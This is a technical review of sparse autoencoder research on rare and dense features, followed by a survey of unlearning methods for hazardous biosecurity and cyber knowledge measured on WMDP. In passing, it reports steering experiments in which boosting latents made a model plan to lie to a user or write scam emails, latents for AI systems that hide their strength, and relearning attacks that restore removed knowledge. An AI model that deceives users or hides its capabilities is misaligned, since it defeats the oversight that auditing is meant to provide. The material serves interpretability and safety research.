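The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active latent, so only a few are active on any token. Some newer designs drop this penalty and keep only the k largest latents on each token, a method known as TopK.

A rare feature adds little to this average. Templeton and colleagues rescale activations so that their mean squared length equals the number of dimensions, and they set λ to 5. With 4,096 dimensions, the mean squared length is therefore 4,096. A feature that fires on one token in a million at size 20 has an energy of 0.0004, as before. If the autoencoder has no latent for it and it lies at right angles to everything else, it adds 400 to the squared error when it fires but only 0.0004 to the average, about one ten-millionth of the mean squared length.

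Giving the feature a latent would save slightly less than 0.0004, because the latent has to pay the penalty. The cheapest value for the latent is 17.5, which is λ/2 below the true size. The remaining error is then 2.5² = 6.25 and the penalty is 5 × 17.5 = 87.5, so the loss on that token falls from 400 to 93.75. In general,

average saving = p × (a − λ/2)²

where p is the firing frequency and a is the size. For this feature the saving is about 0.0003. The formula applies only when a is above λ/2. A feature fainter than that gets no latent however often it fires, so SAEs can miss faint features as well as rare ones.

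A latent adds nothing to the loss on tokens where it is inactive, so an SAE with unlimited latents and training data would still learn the rare feature. In practice, the number of latents is fixed. Suppose an existing latent fires on 1% of tokens, and splitting it into two more specific latents would reduce the loss by 1 on each of those tokens. The split would reduce the average loss by 0.01, about 33 times as much as learning the rare feature would, so training should use a spare latent for the split. Templeton and colleagues saw many such splits. Their smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, and their largest had eleven.

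A training batch of 4,096 tokens also has only a 0.4% chance of including the rare feature. A latent that never fires, which researchers call dead, gets no training signal from the reconstruction error because the ReLU's slope is zero when the latent is inactive. It may stay inactive permanently.

### Concept frequency and dictionary size

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model in 2024. Each SAE used fewer than 300 latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance. A latent counted as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens.

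| Latents | Dead | Live, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. Some of the "dead" latents may have been very rare. In a sample of 10 million tokens, a latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing, and one that fires once in 100 million has a 90% chance. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to leave fewer dead latents. Later SAEs did have far fewer, but they were also much smaller. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 0.06% to 4.6% of latents were dead in five kinds of SAE with 65,536 latents each.

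Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts had a latent, using 100 to 200 single-word names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They gave Sonnet a prompt ending in each name and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. A language model described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept.

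The dictionaries almost always had a latent for elements that appeared often in the training text, but not for those that appeared rarely. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens. The threshold was similar across the four categories. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

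Templeton and colleagues speculate that this follows from Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n. If a dictionary with N live latents covers the N most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to 1/N.

The frequency curve alone can't show whether Sonnet has no features for the missing concepts or the SAEs failed to learn them. The SAEs' training text was very similar to Sonnet's, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other. The SAEs seem at least partly responsible, because Sonnet could name every London borough, and dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

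The information about the other boroughs may still be in the reconstruction, because several latents can identify a concept together. A latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would be enough to identify New York City. So failing to find a latent for a particular toxin is only weak evidence that the model knows nothing about it, and doesn't even prove that the SAE discards the information.

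### Good scores without rare features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can explain most of the variance in a model's activations and still miss most of the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested this on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. The rarest features fired about three times in a million samples and the most common about six times in a hundred. Four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents, explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

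The features' frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so we calculate that the rarest half produced only about 0.7% of all firings. Because the features' sizes didn't depend on frequency, an SAE could miss all 1,600 of these rare features and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance.

Frequency doesn't explain the whole failure, though. When every feature fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs recovered almost none, yet they still explained about 67% of the variance. With 20 features active at a time in only 100 dimensions, an SAE can apparently rebuild the activations fairly well from many different sets of wrong directions.

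On real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. In one version, each latent's direction stayed at its random starting value. In another it could move, but only while its cosine with the starting direction was at least 0.8. In a third, the directions were free but the vectors that determine when each latent fires stayed random. These are the main results for Gemma-2-2B:

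| Evaluation | Fully trained | Handicapped |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a description predicts firing | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Training could still adjust some of the weights in each version of the handicapped SAEs, so they weren't entirely random. A cosine of 0.8, for example, leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change. Even so, if these evaluations measured whether an SAE had found the model's own features, the fully trained SAEs should have scored much higher.

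A latent can fire rarely and have a clear description without corresponding to a feature that the model uses, a distinction that Shi and colleagues also make. How often a latent fires depends partly on the SAE's dictionary. When an SAE splits one common feature into eleven specific latents, each is rarer than the original feature, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Dark matter

Researchers sometimes use "dark matter" both for the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct and for rare features that have no latent in the SAE, so the two are easily confused.

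Missing rare features could in principle account for all of the unexplained variance, even if each contributes a negligible amount on average. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, 35% of the variance would be about 1,430 on the scale used above. A missing feature of size 20 contributes 400 when it fires, so it would take an average of between three and four missing features firing per token to reach that total. If there were about 36 million such features, each could be as rare as one token in 10 million.

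But the sparsity penalty could explain the error more simply. It lowers each active latent by λ/2 = 2.5, which adds 6.25 to the squared error for each one. About 230 active latents at right angles to one another would therefore produce the whole 1,430, even if no features were missing. This is only an illustration because Anthropic hasn't published Sonnet's width, but Sonnet's SAEs did average up to 300 active latents per token.

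*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides an SAE's error into a part that a linear map can predict from the original activation and a nonlinear remainder. The size of the nonlinear part was harder to predict from the activation, which suggests that it may contain fewer features that the SAE has yet to learn. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part also had a higher reconstruction loss and less interpretable latents than one trained on the linear part. Some of the linear part may well consist of missing features that a larger dictionary would find, but the nonlinear part probably contains fewer of them, so the size of the total error is a poor estimate of how much rare content an SAE has missed.

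### Training on a rare subject

Instead of training a dictionary with a billion latents, researchers can make the rare subject common in the SAE's training text. If a feature fires on one token in a million in general text but one in a thousand in physics papers, a latent for that feature reduces the SAE's average training loss a thousand times as much when the SAE is trained on physics papers.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, developed this into a method. They started with about 9,200 tokens from physics papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a large web corpus. They then trained a general SAE for Gemma-2B, with 16,384 latents, further on this text. For a given number of active latents, its reconstructions preserved the model's predictions on physics text better than those of an SAE trained further on the whole corpus. Searching by meaning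 worked better than searching by keywords, especially when the test text had a different format. Training on the original physics sample several times made the SAE worse on text in a new format, presumably because it had learned the style of the papers.

The specialised SAE also covered more rare words. Muhamed and colleagues counted a word as covered if it was among the ten words that some latent most directly promotes in the model's output. This is indirect evidence, because a latent can promote a word without firing on text about the concept that word names, and can represent a concept without promoting its name.

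They also changed the loss to give more weight to tokens that the SAE reconstructs badly. If Lᵢ is the ordinary loss on token i, the tilted loss is

(1/t) × ln(average of e^(t × Lᵢ))

When t is close to zero, this is close to the ordinary average, and when t is very large, it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose a batch has 999 tokens with a loss of 1 and one token with a loss of 10. An ordinary average gives the badly reconstructed token 0.1% of the weight in training. With t = 1, its weight is e¹⁰/(999e + e¹⁰), or about 89%.

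SAEs trained this way detected more concepts and had more interpretable latents, but offered less precise control over individual concepts. The tilt gives more weight to tokens that are hard to reconstruct, whether or not they are rare, so it could also give more weight to noise. Muhamed and colleagues apply it within each batch, so it can't help an SAE learn a feature that isn't in the batch. A one-in-a-million feature would be missing from more than 99% of batches of general text, so the tilt can't replace selecting relevant text.

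The best-known result for specialised SAEs comes from a classifier that had learned to infer people's professions from their gender, because all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. Deleting latents tied to gender made the classifier more accurate, and accuracy on the group it classified worst was 12.5% higher with specialised SAEs than with general ones. This shows that specialised SAEs can be better tools for editing, but not that they are better at finding rare features, since gender is a common one.

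For safety, the main limitation is that somebody has to know which subject to look for, and if they do, an SAE may not be the best tool. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review a comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks in which classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations, even when examples of the concept were scarce. They argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to specify. The frequency bias does the most harm in this use, because an auditor looking for an unexpected dangerous feature needs a general dictionary, which is likely to leave out rare features.

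### Latents that are almost always on

At the other extreme, every SAE has some latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, and a few that fire on about half. SAEs are supposed to produce sparse latents, but *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the dense ones reflect something in the model's activations rather than an accident of training. The researchers took activations from a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents, and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again.

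Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so the SAE needs two latents to describe a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some pairs track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, which is useful on every token. Others seem to track which of two topics is active in the current passage, and their meaning changes from one passage to the next. When Sun and colleagues steered the model along these directions, a judge could nearly always match the result to one of the two topics from the same passage, but couldn't tell in 53 to 80% of cases when given examples from other passages.

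About 40% of the dense latents in this SAE align with the ten directions that the model's unembedding matrix weights least. These latents fire often and carry a lot of energy, but the corresponding singular values are tiny. Deleting one of them changed the model's confidence in its predictions far more than deleting a typical latent. The change was much smaller when the final normalisation was held fixed, as with the confidence neurons in GPT-2. Deleting some of the others changed confidence very little, so firing often doesn't guarantee a large effect.

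### Frequency and causal effect

The most direct test of whether rare features matter more is to delete latents that fire at different rates and compare how much the next-token probabilities change. Deleting a strongly active latent changes the activation more than deleting a weakly active one, so a fair comparison must adjust for the size of the activation change.

Rarity alone is no reason to expect a latent to have a larger effect at a given strength, because frequency cancels out of the ratio of importance to energy. A rare latent would have a higher ratio than a common latent of the same size only if it changed the output more when active.

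Such a test leaves out any latent too rare to appear in the text, because researchers can only delete a latent on a token where it fires. It may also exaggerate the power of common latents relative to rare ones if it measures each latent where it fires most strongly, as is usual. For a common latent, this picks the strongest of perhaps thousands of firings, but for a rare one it picks the strongest of only a few. Correcting for size removes only part of this bias.

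A latent's effect seems to be stable when researchers hold the token fixed. Noël trained six dictionaries from the same starting point with slightly different settings. When test tokens in Gemma-2-2B were selected separately for each dictionary, differences between dictionaries on particular latents accounted for 7.6% of the variance in measured effects. When all six used the same tokens, this fell to about zero. With more text, the separately selected tokens matched less often, so a larger test set doesn't solve the problem.

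Deleting a latent shows its effect on the output more reliably than measuring how strongly it activates. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latent for the Los Angeles Lakers had one of the five largest effects on the answer, "Sacramento", but was the 70th most active across the prompt, and the latent for California was the 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, but *Beyond Input Activations* also found that most latents had almost no influence on the output.

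A rare latent can also come to represent part of a common feature, which is called feature absorption. Suppose the word *short* activates a common feature, "starts with S", at size 3 and a rare one, "the word *short*", at size 4, and the two are at right angles. Two latents would incur a penalty proportional to 3 + 4 = 7, while a single latent pointing along the sum would incur one proportional to √(3² + 4²) = 5. The SAE therefore tends to learn a latent for "short" that also represents the first letter, and the "starts with S" latent no longer fires on that word. Deleting the latent for "short" then also removes the first-letter information, so the measured effect is larger than that of the rare feature alone.

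Jin and colleagues found no sign that absorption is worse for rarer features among the 26 "starts with" features in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, even though an SAE has less chance to learn rare features properly. If anything, common letters had slightly higher absorption rates. The correlation between a letter's frequency and its absorption rate was +0.30, which is not statistically significant, and the rank correlation was +0.40, which is only just significant. Q, J and X all had absorption rates below 10%. But even words that begin with Q are far more common than one in a million, so we can infer little from this about the features that SAEs are most likely to miss.

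### Finding text that activates a rare latent

To understand a latent, researchers usually look for text that activates it strongly. For a very rare latent, this may require an enormous corpus, so an alternative is to have a language model write the text. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to do this. The copy receives a direction and writes a passage, and its reward is the highest cosine similarity between that direction and the original model's activations on the passage.

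They tested it on 512 latents that it hadn't seen in training, divided into four equal groups by how often they fire in ordinary text. With eight attempts per latent, it activated the rarest group 62% of the time and the other three 97 to 98% of the time. With 64 attempts, these rates rose to 76% for the rarest group and at least 99% for the others. Even then, the typical rare latent reached only 37% of its strongest activation in a corpus of 10 million tokens. A second SAE with about 2 million latents showed the same trend, from 18% in the rarest group to 79% in the most common.

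This measures how hard a latent is to activate, not what it does when active. Generated text can still activate the difficult latents, since a language model could write new passages that worked when De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave it real ones as examples. They conjecture that a direction alone sometimes doesn't contain enough information about the context in which a latent fires. Latents that respond to position were also difficult. The method failed on 29% of latents for lists and tables but only 0.1% of latents for topics.

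The result means that generating text is least reliable for the latents that an ordinary corpus is least likely to activate. So a safety auditor who uses both methods could still miss a rare latent that responds to a specific trigger.

### Latents for dangerous subjects

Templeton and colleagues found latents related to dangerous behaviour in Claude 3 Sonnet, including ones for biological weapons, backdoors in code, scam emails, flattery, secrecy and AI systems that hide their strength. They tested several by holding each at a value well above its natural range. At five times its maximum, a latent for insecure code made Sonnet write a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw, in a case where it normally wouldn't. At the same strength, the secrecy latent made it plan to lie to the user. Raising the scam latent could make it write a scam email despite its safety training.

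They warn against reading much into this. Any wide range of training text will include stories about betrayal and discussions of weapons, and a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie. They also say that their work doesn't show that any of the latents are useful for safety. The steering experiments show that a latent can influence behaviour when someone forces it to an extreme value, but not how much it matters at its normal strength.

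Templeton and colleagues don't report whether these latents fire less often than latents for equally specialised harmless subjects, so their results don't show whether the dangerous ones are unusually rare. They searched for these latents deliberately, often with prompts about the subject. Several, including those for insecure code, secrecy and flattery, were in the smallest dictionary. If the frequency rule holds for such subjects, the concepts are probably not much rarer than one in a million tokens. The biological weapons latent fires on general discussion of the subject, such as how hard an attack would be to detect, which doesn't show that the model knows a laboratory protocol. The steps of a protocol may involve many other latents or have none of their own.

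De Schamphelaere and colleagues incidentally tested whether rare latents have more dangerous content when they asked Claude Sonnet 5 to describe each of their 512 latents from 16 texts meant to activate it. When the texts were real passages from the corpus, Claude's content filter blocked the request for only 6 latents, none of them in the rarest quarter. When their trained model wrote the texts, the filter blocked the request for 56 latents, 31 of them in the rarest quarter. These refusals therefore seem to come from the generated texts, which often failed to activate the rare latents. Six refusals are too few to show that rare latents are safer, and a content filter is a crude measure of danger, but the results from real passages give no sign that rare latents are more dangerous than common ones.

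## Where unlearning experiments locate hazardous knowledge

Unlearning is extra training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model and leave everything else intact. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 work best when they avoid changing the directions with the most variance. The experiments test hazardous knowledge directly, but they are better evidence about which changes last than about whether models store that knowledge in low-variance directions.

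### A test of hazardous knowledge

Most of these experiments use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. A public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to, resembles or is a component of hazardous knowledge. The specialists also removed sensitive material.

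A model that scores low on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. Experiments on WMDP can therefore locate knowledge that is close to hazardous, but not the most dangerous knowledge.

Unlearning methods use a forget set, such as sentences that state the answers to WMDP questions, and usually a retain set, such as ordinary biology text. One simple method raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. Another, RMU, pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random vector.

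### Whether the knowledge comes back

A model's internal layers can contain the right answer even when its output is wrong. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, trained image classifiers to forget one class of object. One method reduced accuracy on that class to zero, but a linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer still identified it 92% of the time. This doesn't prove that the network retained knowledge of the class, because the same test gave 77% for a network never trained on that class.

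Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a stricter test. They chose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made the model unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on the others. If accuracy on the held-out facts returns, the model must still have contained them. The measure is

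recovery rate = (held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

The recovery rate for knowledge from the model's original training was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that even training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance.

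A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a separate part of the model, and retraining on some facts might then fail to uncover the others. They tried to create such a case by training a model to hide some people's birthdays but not others', and retraining still raised accuracy from 35% to 83%. The possibility still matters for the three newer methods, which deliberately target whatever is specific to each fact.

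### Removing what facts have in common

The oldest of the three comes from Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. It starts from the way training changes a weight matrix. For one token, the change is

ΔW = −η g aᵀ

where a is the activation entering the matrix, g is the slope of the unlearning loss with respect to the matrix's output, and η is the step size. On some other token, whose activation is a′, this changes the output by −η g (a·a′). Unlearning one fact therefore disturbs another in proportion to how much their activations overlap.

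The updates that remove different facts from a model can overlap heavily. Sondej and Yang calculated the update that would make a small model forget that the capital of France is Paris. Its cosine similarity with the update for forgetting that the capital of Spain is Madrid was 0.84. Most of what the model represents at that point in the sentence concerns capitals, countries and grammar rather than France in particular.

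CIR removes the shared part before computing the update. It runs the forget text through the model and collects the activations and gradients at each MLP. It then finds their average direction m and their top principal components v₁, v₂ and so on, and subtracts them:

a′ = a − (a·m)m

a_pure = a′ − (a′·v₁)v₁ − (a′·v₂)v₂ − …

The same procedure gives g_pure, and the update replaces a and g with the purified vectors. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and recalculated the components after each pass through the data.

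Suppose the activations for France and Spain each have a component of 10 along a shared direction and a component of 1 along a separate direction of their own. The dot product of France's activation with itself is 101, and with Spain's it is 100, so an ordinary update aimed at France disturbs Spain 99% as much as France. After CIR removes the shared direction, the dot products are 1 and 0. The update no longer affects Spain, but it needs a step 101 times as large to have the same effect on France.

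The method relies on the assumption that whatever many texts have in common is irrelevant to the fact being unlearned, whether or not that fact is dangerous. Sondej and Yang expected this assumption to suit knowledge better than tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose representations are often common to many texts.

Unlearning with CIR on Llama-3.1-8B stopped when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. The baseline methods were allowed a 3% rise because they had almost no effect at 0.1%. After retraining, CIR had still reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the best baseline on biology questions and 30 times as much on cybersecurity questions. These ratios are large mainly because the baselines' lasting effect was close to zero.

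Some of the accuracy that returned after retraining may have come from guessing the longest option. That option was correct for 52% of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which retraining helped, compared with 14% of seven other questions.

### Predicted recovery

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured what fraction of unlearning's change to each principal component of Llama-3.1-8B's MLP activations was reversed by relearning. Standard unlearning mostly changed the components with the most variance. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but a smaller fraction of the changes to low-variance components.

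They derive an approximate formula for this,

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. The variance appears because activations enter twice. A training step changes the weights along a direction in proportion to the activation there, and the effect of that change on the output is again proportional to the activation. Each step thus removes a fraction of about cσ² of whatever change remains.

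If cσ²T is 5 for a dominant component, relearning reverses 99.3% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, cσ²T is 0.05 and relearning reverses only 4.9%. Reversing 99.3% of the change in that component would take 100 times as many steps. The derivation assumes that the model responds almost linearly to small weight changes, so the formula describes the trend but doesn't predict exact values.

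### Minor Component Unlearning

Xiao and colleagues used this result to design Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). MCU subtracts the average direction and the top components from the activations that the unlearning loss measures, so changes along dominant components do not improve the loss. CIR applies similar filtering to the weight update instead, and the two methods can be combined.

The table shows percentage accuracy after relearning, where guessing would give 25%. "MLP breaking" is a loss from Sondej and Yang that pushes each MLP's output on forget text to be perpendicular to its original output. "Years" consists of dates of twentieth-century events.

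| Method | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Bio | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 54.6 | 49.8 | 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 53.9 | 48.7 | 54.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 50.5 | 47.6 | 37.4 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 43.3 | 39.5 | 33.7 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

On the two hazardous subjects, targeting minor components in the loss has almost no effect by itself. On WMDP-Cyber, it lowers accuracy after relearning from 54.6% to 53.9%, but when added to CIR, it lowers accuracy from 50.5% to 43.3%. Xiao and colleagues note that restricting the loss to minor components doesn't strictly confine the weight changes to them. This probably explains the difference, because CIR filters the weight changes themselves.

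The comparison with RMU isn't entirely fair, because the versions with and without MCU had forgotten different amounts before relearning. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared versions of MLP breaking with CIR that had nearly equal accuracy before relearning. After relearning, accuracy on WMDP-Cyber was 38.9% without MCU and 32.6% with it. On WMDP-Bio, the figures were 29.6% and 25.4%, respectively. The held-out fifths of the datasets contain only about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions, so differences of a few points could be noise.

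A further control shows that it matters which directions MCU removes. On WMDP-Cyber, accuracy after relearning was 31.6% when MCU removed 32 directions (the average and the top 31 components). Accuracy was 37.6% when Xiao and colleagues removed 32 random directions instead, and 36.9% when they removed 32 components from just below the top. Both of these control results are about the same as with CIR alone.

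This is good evidence that unlearning should avoid the dominant directions, but it is little evidence of where the knowledge is. The model has 4,096 dimensions, and the "minor components" are the 4,064 outside the dominant 32. Many of those may have quite a lot of variance.

Like avoiding dominant directions, sharpness-aware minimisation can make unlearning last. It looks for changes that survive small disturbances to the weights. Combined with CIR and MLP breaking, it lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy after relearning to 28.5%, better than MCU's 31.6%, though MCU did better on the other two datasets.

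### RepSelect

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, replaced the sharp cut-off with gradual damping. They first train a small temporary add-on that makes the model express the unwanted knowledge or behaviour more strongly. With the add-on active, they make one pass through the forget set and add up the gradient for each MLP weight matrix. They then take the SVD of that gradient and shrink its 512 leading directions:

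a′ = a − Σ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ)(a·vᵢ)vᵢ

Here λᵢ is the singular value of direction vᵢ, and λ_min is the smallest of the 512 singular values. A direction whose singular value is ten times λ_min keeps a tenth of its component, and the 512th direction keeps all of its own. RepSelect does the same on the output side. It applies a single update and discards the add-on.

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three models and five datasets, and stopped each method once it had disrupted predictions on Wikipedia text by the same amount. They then measured how much unlearning still lowered the probability of the unwanted answer after relearning. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect's drop was 4 to 40 times that of the best of five baselines, with a median of 10. For Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP-Bio, the probability after relearning was 16.8% without unlearning, 14.8% with a baseline called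 NPO (a drop of 2.0 percentage points) and 3.8% with RepSelect (a drop of 13.0 points).

They also measured where the weight changes fell in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The baselines placed 33 to 41% of their update in the top 50 principal components of the forget text, while RepSelect placed only about 6% there. These percentages cover only the part of the update that lies within the components they analysed. If they analysed 400, as in their other tables, an update spread evenly over them would have 12.5% in the top 50. RepSelect's share would then be about half that figure, and the baselines' shares about three times it.

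RepSelect's damping should lower its share, so the low share isn't independent evidence of where knowledge is located. The share for relearning is more informative. When Sondej and colleagues simulated a relearning attack, 34% of its update fell in the top 50, about the same as for the baselines. Relearning can easily undo the baselines' changes because it acts mainly in the same places.

### Are the top components unspecific?

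Sondej and colleagues compared the variance of activations on hazardous biology sentences with the variance on ordinary biology text, and the ratio was highest in the top components. This seems to contradict their description of those components as not specific to the forget set at all. The last row of this table is 100% minus the other shares in each column.

| Components, ranked on forget text | Share of forget variance | Share of retain variance | Ratio |
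|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 |
| 301–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 |
| All others | 35.1% | 72.2% | 0.5 |

The top components are the most specific to the forget set, relative to ordinary biology text. Components outside the top 400 account for a larger share of the variance on ordinary text than on forget text. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because PCA defines the top components as those that capture the most variance in the forget text. But the paper also reports supporting evidence from three other models, where the top components aligned with the average difference between forget and retain text more than 20 times as closely as the low-variance components did.

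The best explanation is that the top components are specific to the subject but not to any one fact. In a smaller Llama model, they correspond to words such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks". Hazardous biology sentences mention viruses more often than biology text in general, which raises the ratio. But thousands of harmless sentences also mention viruses, and damaging the model's representation of viruses would affect all of them.

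The damage depends on the absolute amount of retain variance along a component, not on the ratio. Each of the top ten components holds about 0.45% of retain variance, roughly 13 times as much as each component from 301 to 400. The appendix to *RepSelect* gives the update that reduces knowledge of the forget set most for a fixed amount of disturbance to the retain set. In simplified form, the step along each component should be

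step ∝ (forgetting signal) / (retain variance)

This doesn't forbid changes in the top components, but it makes them small.

We can use the table to estimate how much each group would contribute to this ideal update. If the square of the forgetting signal is proportional to forget variance, each component's contribution is proportional to its ratio, so a component in the top ten would contribute about nine times as much as one outside the top 400. But a layer with 4,096 dimensions has 3,696 components outside the top 400. Together they would contribute about 70% of the update, and the top ten less than 2%. This supports a weaker claim that Sondej and colleagues also make, that low-variance directions each carry less signal but together carry most of it.

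They report that the top 50 components hold 36.4% of retain variance in Llama, which conflicts with the table's figure of 14.4% for the top 100. The 36.4% would make sense as a share of the variance within the top 400, but the corresponding figure for Qwen would not.

The sentences that activate individual components also don't sort neatly by danger. In Llama-3.2-3B, sentences about anthrax and terrorism activated the top component most strongly. Technical details about a laboratory virus activated the 400th, but so did a sentence about a plant disease spreading between fields. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three sentences that most activated the 400th component only identified the cause of whooping cough as a bacterium.

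### Why changes in minor components last

According to the recovery formula, relearning is slow wherever the variance is low, whatever the change was. A harmless fact erased along minor components would therefore also be slow to return. Unlearning there would last if it removed dangerous knowledge stored in those components, but it could also last just because the variance is low.

Xiao and colleagues similarly interpret CIR as favouring weight changes with low curvature, the measure Merullo and colleagues used to study memorised text. Here, low curvature means that the change hardly affects the loss on the relearning data, so further training should do little to reverse it.

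Small gradients may not be the whole explanation. Sondej and colleagues tried relearning only within the low-variance directions, with steps up to ten times the normal size. For Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP-Bio, this raised the probability of the correct answer from 2.0% to 2.7%, less than the 3.8% that ordinary relearning reached. The largest steps broke the model. If small steps had been the only obstacle, larger ones should have recovered more. The test isn't conclusive, because a component with a hundredth of the variance would need 100 times as much training, and the steps were at most ten times larger.

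The relearning data may also lack the information needed to restore the held-out knowledge. Xiao and colleagues argue that dominant components represent what related facts share, so training on some facts repairs those components for the rest. Minor components represent details of particular facts, which other facts contain no information about. On this account, the held-out knowledge would never return, however long the training, whereas the formula predicts that it eventually would. Much longer relearning could help distinguish the two explanations.

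Neither explains why RepSelect also causes more forgetting before any relearning. When Sondej and colleagues confined the update to one range of components at a time, the lower-variance ranges generally produced more forgetting from the start. This is probably because changes there disrupt the model less on ordinary text, so the method can make larger changes before it reaches its limit. Consistent with this, the variant they now recommend uses the retain text to find the directions to avoid and divides by the squares of the singular values. The most important property of a direction seems to be that it is barely active on text where the developer wants to preserve the model's behavior.

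The experiments show that the model uses directions outside the top few when it answers WMDP questions. RepSelect's update, which largely avoids the top directions, lowered the probability of correct biology answers from 16.0% to 2.0% before relearning, with almost no loss on a general knowledge exam. But interrupting a computation at one point doesn't show that the model stores the relevant knowledge there, or only there.

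### Harmless facts as a control

Targeting minor components was not consistently more or less effective on hazardous facts than on the harmless dates in Years. If those components held dangerous knowledge in particular, targeting them should work better on the hazardous facts. Adding MCU to RMU lowered accuracy after relearning by 9.4 percentage points on Years, but only by 0.7 on WMDP-Cyber and 1.1 on WMDP-Bio. Adding it to RMU and CIR helped more on the two hazardous subjects, by 7.2 and 8.1 points, compared with 3.7 on Years. Adding it to MLP breaking and CIR again helped most on Years, by 8.5 points, compared with 5.6 and 3.3 on the hazardous subjects.

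RepSelect gives a similar result. One of its five datasets contains facts about ten famous people, and its advantage over the baselines there was within the same range of 4 to 40 times on all three models. It also beat the baselines on two datasets that concern behaviour rather than obscure facts, namely flattering the user and giving advice on harming animals. The common factor seems to be that each dataset differs in a specific way from the text that the model should still handle normally.

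These controls aren't matched for rarity, since models have probably seen the dates of major events and facts about celebrities far more often than the details of viral genetics. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) found that knowledge that appeared more often in training was harder to unlearn, both in small models trained on invented biographies and in OLMo-7B. If hazardous facts had been easier to remove, rarity could have explained the difference.

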